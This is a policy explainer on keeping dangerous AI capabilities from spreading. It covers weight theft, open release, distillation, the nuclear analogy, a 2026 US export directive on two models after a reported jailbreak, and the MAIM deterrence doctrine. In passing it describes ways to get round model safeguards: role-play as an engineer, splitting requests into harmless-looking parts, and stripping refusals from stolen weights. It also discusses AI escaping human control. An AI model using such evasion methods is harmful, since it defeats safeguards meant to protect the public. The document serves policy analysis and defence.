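# Nonproliferation of dangerous AI capabilities: standing frameworks and reactive responses

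## What it means to keep an AI capability from spreading

Some AI models can help people break into computer systems, and later ones may help people make biological weapons. Proliferation is the spread of such dangerous capabilities to new actors, such as criminals, terrorist groups or hostile states. Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy, is the attempt to prevent that spread. Diffusion is the general spread of a technology through trade, publication, copying and falling cost, and much of it is harmless or useful. Proliferation and diffusion are hard to separate in practice because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help a hospital repair its network or help a gang hold that network to ransom.

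When a developer tests a new model and finds that it can do serious harm, someone must decide whether to sell it, restrict it or hold it back. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which has strong hacking abilities, too dangerous for public release and, as Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* recounts, gave it to about 50 industry partners so that they could strengthen their defences. A government could also make the decision, either under a rule it wrote years earlier or by an order its officials draft that week. Whoever decides needs a test result, a threshold of acceptable danger, and an idea of how the capability might spread.

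### How a capability reaches new hands

Suppose a company trains a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time, and names it Alder. Testers discover that Alder can find unknown flaws in the software that runs water-treatment plants and write working attacks that exploit them. The company stores Alder as a very large file of numbers, the model weights. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough computers can run Alder and alter it.

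The company might sell access to Alder while keeping the weights on its own machines, so that customers send requests over the internet and receive answers. It can then train Alder to refuse requests for attacks, filter both requests and answers, and close suspicious accounts. A criminal can sometimes get around these safeguards by posing as a plant engineer or splitting the job into pieces that each look innocent. But the company can study the logs, tighten its filters the next day and, if necessary, switch Alder off for everybody.

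None of this helps once somebody steals the weights. An intruder, or an employee bribed by a foreign government, copies the file to machines the company can't see. The thief can then train the refusals out of Alder.

The company could instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which would make Alder an open-weight model. Outside researchers could then examine it, and small firms could build on it without paying for each request, but attackers could download it too. In *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), Anton Leicht and Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, point out that attackers can remove such a model's safeguards after release, when policymakers may have no way to reverse the decision. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* notes, in the context of weapons of mass destruction, that when a capable model runs on local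 hardware, its maker can no longer detect misuse, enforce limits on its answers or check what the user wants it for.

A rival firm that cannot get the file may still acquire some of Alder's abilities through distillation. It opens accounts, sends Alder many thousands of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The rival can then run that model on its own computers under its own rules. Alder's maker may not notice, since a distiller's questions can look just like a customer's.

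Finally, another group may reach the same ability without using Alder. It buys or rents compute (the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run a model) and trains a model from scratch, using published methods and some of its own. Even perfect security and faultless filters at Alder's developer would not prevent this. Only an outside authority can hinder it, by limiting who may buy chips or what people may train with them.

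Each route needs its own control, so proposals tend to combine several. The best-known combination is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The policy analyst Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, lists its three parts as tracking advanced chips, restricting access to the weights of models that people could misuse, and building technical safeguards into the models. Chip tracking addresses independent development, restricting access to weights addresses theft and open release, and safeguards address misuse by customers of a hosted model. Distillation doesn't fit neatly under any of the three, because someone distilling a model never takes its weights and need not ask for any single answer that a filter would block.

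### Deciding before and deciding after

Governments can decide in advance how to respond to a model like Alder. A law might already state that a model able to write working attacks on water plants counts as dangerous, require the company to report such a finding, name the agency that checks it, and list what that agency may do next. A standing framework is a set of such thresholds, legal powers, responsible bodies and planned measures, settled before the capability appears. The other end of the scale is a reactive, or ad hoc, response, in which officials learn about Alder when it alarms them and only then work out what to do.

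A US export control directive from June 2026 falls near the reactive end. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that on 12 June Anthropic announced it had received a letter from the US Department of Commerce notifying it of the directive. The directive suspended all access to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

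Less than two weeks before that letter, a White House executive order started a voluntary process in which developers share models with the government before release. This process resembles a standing framework in part, because the procedure exists before the next dangerous model appears, but it gives officials no power over developers who decline to take part. It also needs people who can test the models. Most of those in the US government work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026.

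A policy's place on this scale depends on timing and preparation, and has little to do with how strict it is. A framework that a legislature wrote years ahead could allow nearly every model through, while the June directive cut off every foreign customer at once. Real cases also mix preparation and reaction. Even the June directive relied on export-control powers older than the models it covered, so the government had a legal tool ready but no plan for using it.

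### Three aims under one word

People who call for AI nonproliferation may want to deny a capability to terrorists and criminals, to keep their own country ahead of rival states, or to prevent humans from losing control of AI systems. These aims overlap enough that a speaker can switch between them without noticing, but a policy that serves one may do nothing for another.

Whether export controls on semiconductors make sense depends on their purpose, which is often unstated. Toner argues that they are useless for preventing someone from stacking eight graphics processors in a basement, which may be all that a terrorist group needs. She thinks they are a much more realistic way to reduce the number of players able to build the computing clusters, some with hundreds of thousands of chips, that train frontier models. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, Toner said there had been "very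 little clarity and very little agreement" about what the American controls were for. Politicians could support hurting China without having to say how they would tell whether the policy was succeeding.

Governments competing for the lead in AI can still share a fear that terrorists will misuse it. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese participants in a long-running unofficial dialogue, who explore whether their two countries could coordinate against misuse by such groups. A government that treats denying chips to a rival and counter-terrorism as one project loses the chance to coordinate, or at least makes coordination harder to explain to the other side.

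Unlike the other risks, loss of control doesn't depend on a capability spreading. If Alder pursued goals that its developers never intended, the danger would begin inside the company's own data centre, even if the weights were perfectly secured. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier development, rates several possible futures by risk. One is a US national project that races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. The paper rates this project's risk of misuse as low, since few people would have access, and its risks of war and loss of control as high. These ratings are two researchers' judgement and follow from a pessimistic view of the technology. Even without that pessimism, confining a model to one national laboratory would keep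 it from terrorists but do nothing to make it act as the laboratory wants.

Some of the confusion may be tactical. From her conversations, Toner has the impression that many advocates who talk publicly about hackers and bioterrorists turn out, when pressed, to worry at least as much about AI takeover. She suspects they see misuse as a more respectable concern to raise. She exempts Hendrycks and colleagues, who address great-power rivalry in a separate part of their strategy and aim their nonproliferation measures only at malicious actors.

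### The nuclear model

Much of the writing on AI nonproliferation uses nuclear weapons as a model. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She selected works that draw such lessons, so the number doesn't measure how common the practice is. But in her broader reading of the field, nuclear models appear to dominate proposals about global catastrophe and international security, while the European Union's AI Act borrows from product-safety law.

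The nuclear regime came together slowly and in pieces. Soon after the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. President Eisenhower tried a softer approach in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, stresses that the speech had several purposes besides safety, including making nuclear technology legitimate despite its risks and shaping the emerging world order.

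The regime centres on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, signed in 1968 and in force since 1970. The treaty's text, on the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, sets out a bargain. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them. All other members promise never to make or acquire them. In exchange, those members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, with access to equipment and knowledge, and every member agrees to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

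Inspections help enforce the bargain. Each member without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA verify that nobody is diverting material from its peaceful nuclear activities to weapons. The treaty's term for these checks is "safeguards", which are unrelated to the safeguards on an AI model. Exporters may not supply fissionable material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under inspection.

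Two later measures closed gaps that events had exposed. In 1974 India, which had stayed outside the treaty, exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they will sell and on what conditions. The treaty also did little to address terrorism, because its obligations fall on states and concern what states acquire. In 2004, soon after the exposure of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540. It requires every country to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials involved. Both measures began as reactions to a shock and became permanent, so the standing framework that writers on AI admire is partly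 made up of reactive responses.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear nonproliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says that efforts to maintain the regime have included decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It attributes whatever success the regime has had to a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, and notes that AI may have no comparable bottleneck.

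The regime is also under strain. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and India, Pakistan and Israel remain outside the treaty. In May 2026, a conference to review the treaty ended without agreement for the third time in a row (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found the members still divided in November over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses. Röhrlich's history suggests that such disputes are normal. Most proliferation crises were about where peaceful use ends and dangerous use begins, and states adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were seldom the most foolproof.

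### Four positions

Experts disagree about how much of this approach AI policy should copy. Hendrycks and colleagues want a security doctrine that combines keeping AI from rogue actors with deterrence between great powers and national competitiveness. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want the government to hire experts, prepare tests and build defences before the next alarming model, so that officials have options besides cracking down or giving in. Toner would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities temporarily and use that time to make society harder to attack. The commentary in AI Frontiers opposes a new framework modelled on the nuclear one and favours upgrading the bodies that already set rules for fields such as medicines, aviation and telecommunications.

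## How the United States responded to dangerous models in 2026

In early 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves who could use their most powerful models. By the end of the year, the federal government had a large part in those decisions, mostly by agreement with the companies and once by order.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic gave a limited release of Mythos Preview to partners it picked itself, through a programme called Project Glasswing. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* notes that such models can find flaws that have gone unnoticed for years in important software. OpenAI announced its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and ran a similar consortium called Daybreak.

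These models changed the administration's thinking, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump had rescinded Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some tasks in the order Trump signed in June 2026 resemble tasks in Biden's.

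### The executive order of 2 June

Officials argued over the new order for months. Some feared that advanced models would make cyberattacks much faster, while others feared that safety reviews would slow the industry. The administration publicly and abruptly changed direction several times. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days to examine a model, and the final version gives it at most 30. Mondaq calls this the most significant change in the final text and a compromise between the two camps.

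On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to set up a review process. The process includes classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and agencies must set a threshold on those tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, has only a consulting role.

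The other part is a voluntary arrangement with developers. A company may ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the definition. If it does, the company may give officials access for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", which may come well before any public launch. The company may also work with officials to choose the partners, though Mondaq notes that the order contains no criteria for doing so.

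Participation is voluntary, and a clause in the order bars anyone from reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

Much of the rest of the order is about defence. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, had to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. Companies and operators of critical infrastructure can choose to join. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms that they are real, and helps decide which to fix first and how to distribute the patches. CISA also had to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The attorney general had to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into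 computers.

The order left much for officials to decide later. The Congressional Research Service observed in July that the order did not define a covered frontier model and provided no new money. The Treasury had made no specific budget request for the clearinghouse. The service also warned that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to join, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

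On the day Trump signed, Anthropic announced that it was widening access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 200. Three days later, Trump signed a separate national security memorandum directing defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to agency staff.

### Fable 5 and the twelfth of June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model (Mondaq, 2026), but Fable 5 has safeguards meant to block dangerous cyber work. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5, which it gave to a much smaller group of users.

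Before the launch, Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that evaluates models) and several private organisations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) puts the total at thousands of hours. None of the testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

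On Thursday 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and told him he was worried that people could jailbreak Anthropic's most powerful models. Anthropic later said that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards by asking it to identify software vulnerabilities, according to The Free Press Journal.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) contains differing accounts of Friday. An administration official said that his colleagues spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source on Anthropic's side described a 1 p.m. call in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" and offered no details.

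Accounts agree more about what happened next. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter summarising reporting by Politico, describes three calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a group that included Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and did not enable a broader jailbreak. Bessent and Cairncross were not convinced and cited an NSA review of Amazon's findings. They urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily. He asked for more time and information, and would not commit to withdrawing it.

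Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m.

### What the directive required

The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence from the Commerce Department before exporting, re-exporting or transferring Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. The requirement took effect immediately and would last until further notice. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, quotes the letter and says Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

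The licence requirement also covered "deemed exports". Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as sending it to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to give access to overseas customers, foreign customers in California and some of its own engineers. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated elsewhere. This definition is slightly narrower than "any foreign national", the phrase in Anthropic's announcement.

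Lutnick's reasons are less clear. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says he noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg's reporters, who also saw the letter, wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing laws on civilian technology that a foreign military's intelligence services could use. The letter probably named a risk without arguing for it. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. As far as these accounts show, it also did not mention a jailbreak, although officials talked about little else that weekend.

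The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models stayed online. Businesses that had built Fable into their products faced an interruption even if all their staff were American. They also had to find out which internal tools and automated agents were sending requests to Fable, because a foreign employee might be using the model without knowing it.

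Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Lawyers disputed whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, and one company sued on 23 June.

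The decision did not go through the usual interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, confirmed this to a House committee in July and said the rules did not require a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Two accounts of the weakness

Anthropic described the problem as minor. By that evening, the government had given it only verbal evidence of a method that "essentially consists of asking the model to read a specific codebase" and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic's staff reviewed a demonstration in which the model identified a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. They found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without any bypass.

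Anthropic also disputed the standard that officials were applying. When it launched Fable, it had said it suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It planned instead to make successful jailbreaks either narrow or very difficult to produce, and to catch them quickly through monitoring. To support that monitoring, it kept customer data for 30 days, a policy its customers disliked. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, no frontier developer could release anything. It did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a process set out in statute.

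The administration's best-known account came from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. In a post on X the next day, he wrote that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. Sacks said officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that, in Sacks's view, the company had dismissed the jailbreak as not serious, while officials feared that Fable's cyber abilities would reach people who should not have them.

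Other officials were blunter. One told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and had distributed the model anyway. Lawrence (2026) reported for Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the warning.

Anthropic and officials largely agree that somebody got past some of Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about how much that person gained. Anthropic compared the result with what other models on sale could already do. Officials appear to have been more concerned with what the bypass might unlock in a model as capable as Mythos. According to Fortune (2026), the company made its comparison during the Friday calls but did not persuade the officials.

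Relations between Anthropic and the government were already strained. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by placing the company on a national security blacklist. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the June controls, according to a separate Fortune article (2026). Officials also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

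### The controls come off

Talks began immediately, and Lutnick held regular calls with Anthropic. By 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On 15 June Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials and Cairncross in Washington.

On Friday 26 June he sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 without a licence to the more than 100 American companies and government agencies on an attached list. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the controls stayed in place for every organisation the administration had not approved.

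As a result, the version with fewer safeguards was temporarily the only one available, and only to a vetted group, while the public version, which had more safeguards, remained unavailable. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not explain what that meant. He also reserved the right to change the licence terms if circumstances changed and to alter the list of approved organisations at any time.

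Customers outside the list, including foreign governments, had no date for regaining access to either model. Semafor reported that European officials and other American allies expressed frustration that they now depended on decisions in Washington. A Commerce Department spokesman emphasized the speed of the work, which had taken two weeks.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. Lutnick said on X that his staff had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Before the controls were lifted, Anthropic had worked with government agencies and Amazon on the reported bypass and had built a new classifier, a filter that recognises this type of request. Anthropic says the filter stops the technique more than 99% of the time, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export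 Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*. The company acknowledged that the filter may also block harmless requests more often. The 99% figure covers only the method Amazon had found, so it does not show how well Fable would resist a new one.

### Who picks the customers

The government also intervened in OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, though without an export control order. At the government's request, OpenAI delayed a planned full public launch and on 26 June released the model to a short list of partners whom officials had approved. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that week that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Axios reported that OpenAI also said the government's reviews of its model were not sustainable.

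In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials meant to make this a regular practice. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration had begun dictating which companies and other organisations could use the newest models. One person said the government would have to explicitly approve each early partner for future releases. If so, Project Glasswing and Daybreak would lose their defining feature, their owners' power to choose the members.

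The White House denied it. An official told the same reporters that the government did not approve companies' releases, that any testing was voluntary, and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". This accurately summarizes the June executive order, but it is harder to reconcile with the list attached to Lutnick's letter or with the way OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 three weeks earlier.

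The administration launched its cybersecurity clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in the same week. The order had set a deadline of 2 July. The clearinghouse's official purpose is to find and repair software flaws, but reports citing anonymous sources, including a person with knowledge of the plans, say it would also put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could have new models.

That Friday the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model that had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had defended the June controls, called the news "concerning" and warned that other countries would not follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down".

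### A framework nobody outside can read

The executive order had given agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary review. They met the deadline, and the White House invited industry partners to a meeting about the resulting framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House refused to disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

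The order called for classified benchmarks. A developer who knew the exact test questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a list of the tasks that worry the NSA would interest an attacker. But the order did not call for the framework itself to be classified. Participation was meant to be voluntary, and a company that cannot read the terms would have difficulty deciding whether to join.

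By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that the large developers had been able to read it, while most open-source developers had not. The framework was still unreleased on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) and on 13 October (Conner, 2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* lists several things that outsiders still could not tell, including which models the framework covers and whether a company that joins may still share its models with other governments. Such sharing matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable before its release. The White House seems not to have published the framework since.

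### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord's safety promises have no dates, and a company that breaks them faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that oversees it. On 4 October, Trump named him to head a "Super Intelligence Force", which is apparently the same body. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

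On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of the six companies, and the White House announced deadlines (CNA, 2026, carrying Reuters). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Each is also to announce by then a process for internal controls that check whether models are behaving as intended, in particular that they do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

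Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding, and the wording about board committees is even weaker. The announced milestones deal with how companies supervise their own systems, not with who may use a model, so they bear more on loss of control than on proliferation. Cryptography was the only item at the meeting that touched on outside threats. Officials repeated their assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies in that field did "not present an immediate and widespread threat".

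### What the next Congress plans

The executive order, the directive, the framework and the accord all came from the administration, not Congress. In July, the Congressional Research Service was still asking whether legislators might prefer mandatory testing of some models before release.

A new Congress will answer that question. Democrats won both chambers in November's midterm elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

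How Congress will organise its work on AI is unclear. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House in January, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one because it would take work from their own committees. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint House-Senate committee. Schumer has not taken a position on the idea.

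House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. They want it to respond rapidly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. It would use members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community to work out what happened and advise Congress, but a caucus cannot compel anyone to answer its questions.

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has the most concrete legislative plan, a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies to report more safety incidents, and would add disclosure and audits where AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would override only state AI laws that are less strict. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress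 to go further and let the government halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

Any such bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote to override his veto, and the Democrats' majorities fall short of two-thirds.

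## The case for a security doctrine with nonproliferation as one part

The June directive covered two models from one company, and the executive order was mostly about hacking. Fifteen months before the directive, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that governments need a much larger plan, comparable to the one the United States and its allies developed for nuclear weapons. The proposed plan has three parts: nonproliferation, which aims to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists; deterrence, which aims to stop any state from using AI to dominate the rest; and competitiveness, which means strengthening a country's economy and armed forces with AI.

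Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built such a system, and readers who think it is a long way off may find the deterrence part premature. The nonproliferation part depends on a weaker assumption, since a model could help a small group make a pathogen or shut down a power grid without being superintelligent.

### Why they think single measures fail

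Hendrycks and colleagues start from three dangers. A rival state could use AI to gain an overwhelming military advantage, terrorists could carry out attacks that used to require a state's resources, and an AI system could escape human control. They find that each strategy others had proposed addresses some of these dangers but ignores or worsens the others.

With no restrictions on developers, chips or models, companies could skip tests for weapons-related abilities, and anyone could buy the chips, including China. Supporters of this hands-off approach favor it so that American companies can move as fast as possible and stay ahead of China.

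A moratorium would halt development, either immediately or once models showed some hazardous ability. The authors object that states have no good way to confirm that others have stopped, so a government that suspected cheating would have a reason to cheat too.

Others have called for a national project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, that would reach superintelligence first and give the United States a monopoly. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that China would notice the project and try to steal from it or sabotage it. A team rushing to finish before that happened would also be more likely to lose control of what it was building.

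Western governments faced a similar set of connected problems in the Cold War. They deterred the Soviet Union from attacking, tried to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, and contained Soviet power by other means. Hendrycks and colleagues keep deterrence and nonproliferation but replace containment with competitiveness. They combine the three because a government that pursued only one would remain exposed to other threats. A country with perfect controls against terrorists could still lose its independence to a rival with far better AI. Leading the world in AI would not prevent a few people from starting an epidemic with a stolen model.

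### Deterring states and denying terrorists

The doctrine is meant to influence what rival states choose to do and to limit what terrorists are able to do. Suppose a foreign government and a criminal gang both obtain Alder, the imaginary model from earlier that can attack water plants. The government has cities, an economy and water plants to lose, so it has reason to fear retaliation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that no rival has taken down the US power grid. The gang has no territory to strike, and investigators may never learn who its members are. A terrorist group might even welcome retaliation. Threats are poor protection against such groups, so the defender has to keep them from getting Alder.

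Denial works less well against a great power. China has its own chipmakers, researchers and spies. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney judge that China very likely could steal an American model if it wanted to. A defender that can't keep a capability from a state can still try to influence how the state uses it.

Some cases fall between the two groups. A government may shelter hackers and claim to know nothing about them, or pass a stolen model to a militia it supports. Neither threats nor denial of access would then work quite as intended.

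### Three kinds of security

The nonproliferation part consists of compute security, information security and AI security, each taken from existing controls on weapons of mass destruction.

Compute security deals with the high-end chips used in AI data centres. The authors compare these chips with enriched uranium, because the amount someone holds largely determines what they can build. Governments would control the chips mainly through export licensing. A seller would tell the licensing authority (in the United States, the Commerce Department) which chips it was selling, who was buying them and whether the buyer planned to resell them. Inspectors would check that the chips were at the locations listed in the paperwork. Owners would have to show that they had properly disposed of worn-out chips, to keep them off the black market. Manufacturers could also add software that reports a chip's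 location, or that disables the chip if someone moves it to an unauthorised place.

The precedents for restricting AI chips are controls on fissile material and on the ingredients of chemical weapons. Inspectors watch those inputs because a finished weapon is much easier to hide. The comparison between chips and uranium is imperfect, but chips do come from a small number of factories. Toner doubts that denying access to dangerous capabilities can work for long, because the computing power needed for any given capability keeps falling.

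Information security covers the model weights and the research know-how behind them. AI companies would do most of this work, under pressure from governments to do it well. The companies would limit how many employees can reach the weights, watch for bribed or blackmailed staff, and pay people to attempt break-ins. The authors also oppose publishing the weights of a model that could help someone cause mass casualties. States have long guarded the details of bomb design in much the same way.

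AI security is about what a model will do for its users. Besides using refusals and filters, developers would check the identity of customers who need sensitive help. A vaccine researcher could then get detailed answers about viruses that an anonymous user couldn't. This proposal takes the idea of filtering requests from companies that make DNA to order, many of which compare each order with a list of known pathogens and refuse any that match.

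All this requires some idea of which AI capabilities are dangerous enough to control. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the strategy's appendix names highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Terrorists would have obvious uses for the first two. Autonomous research matters more in the contest between states, because a country whose AI systems could improve themselves might pull far ahead of the others.

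### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state appeared to be seeking dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin by spying on it and corrupting its training runs. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and eventually missile strikes. A state that expected sabotage would have less reason to try.

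The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But sabotage under MAIM would be preemptive, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

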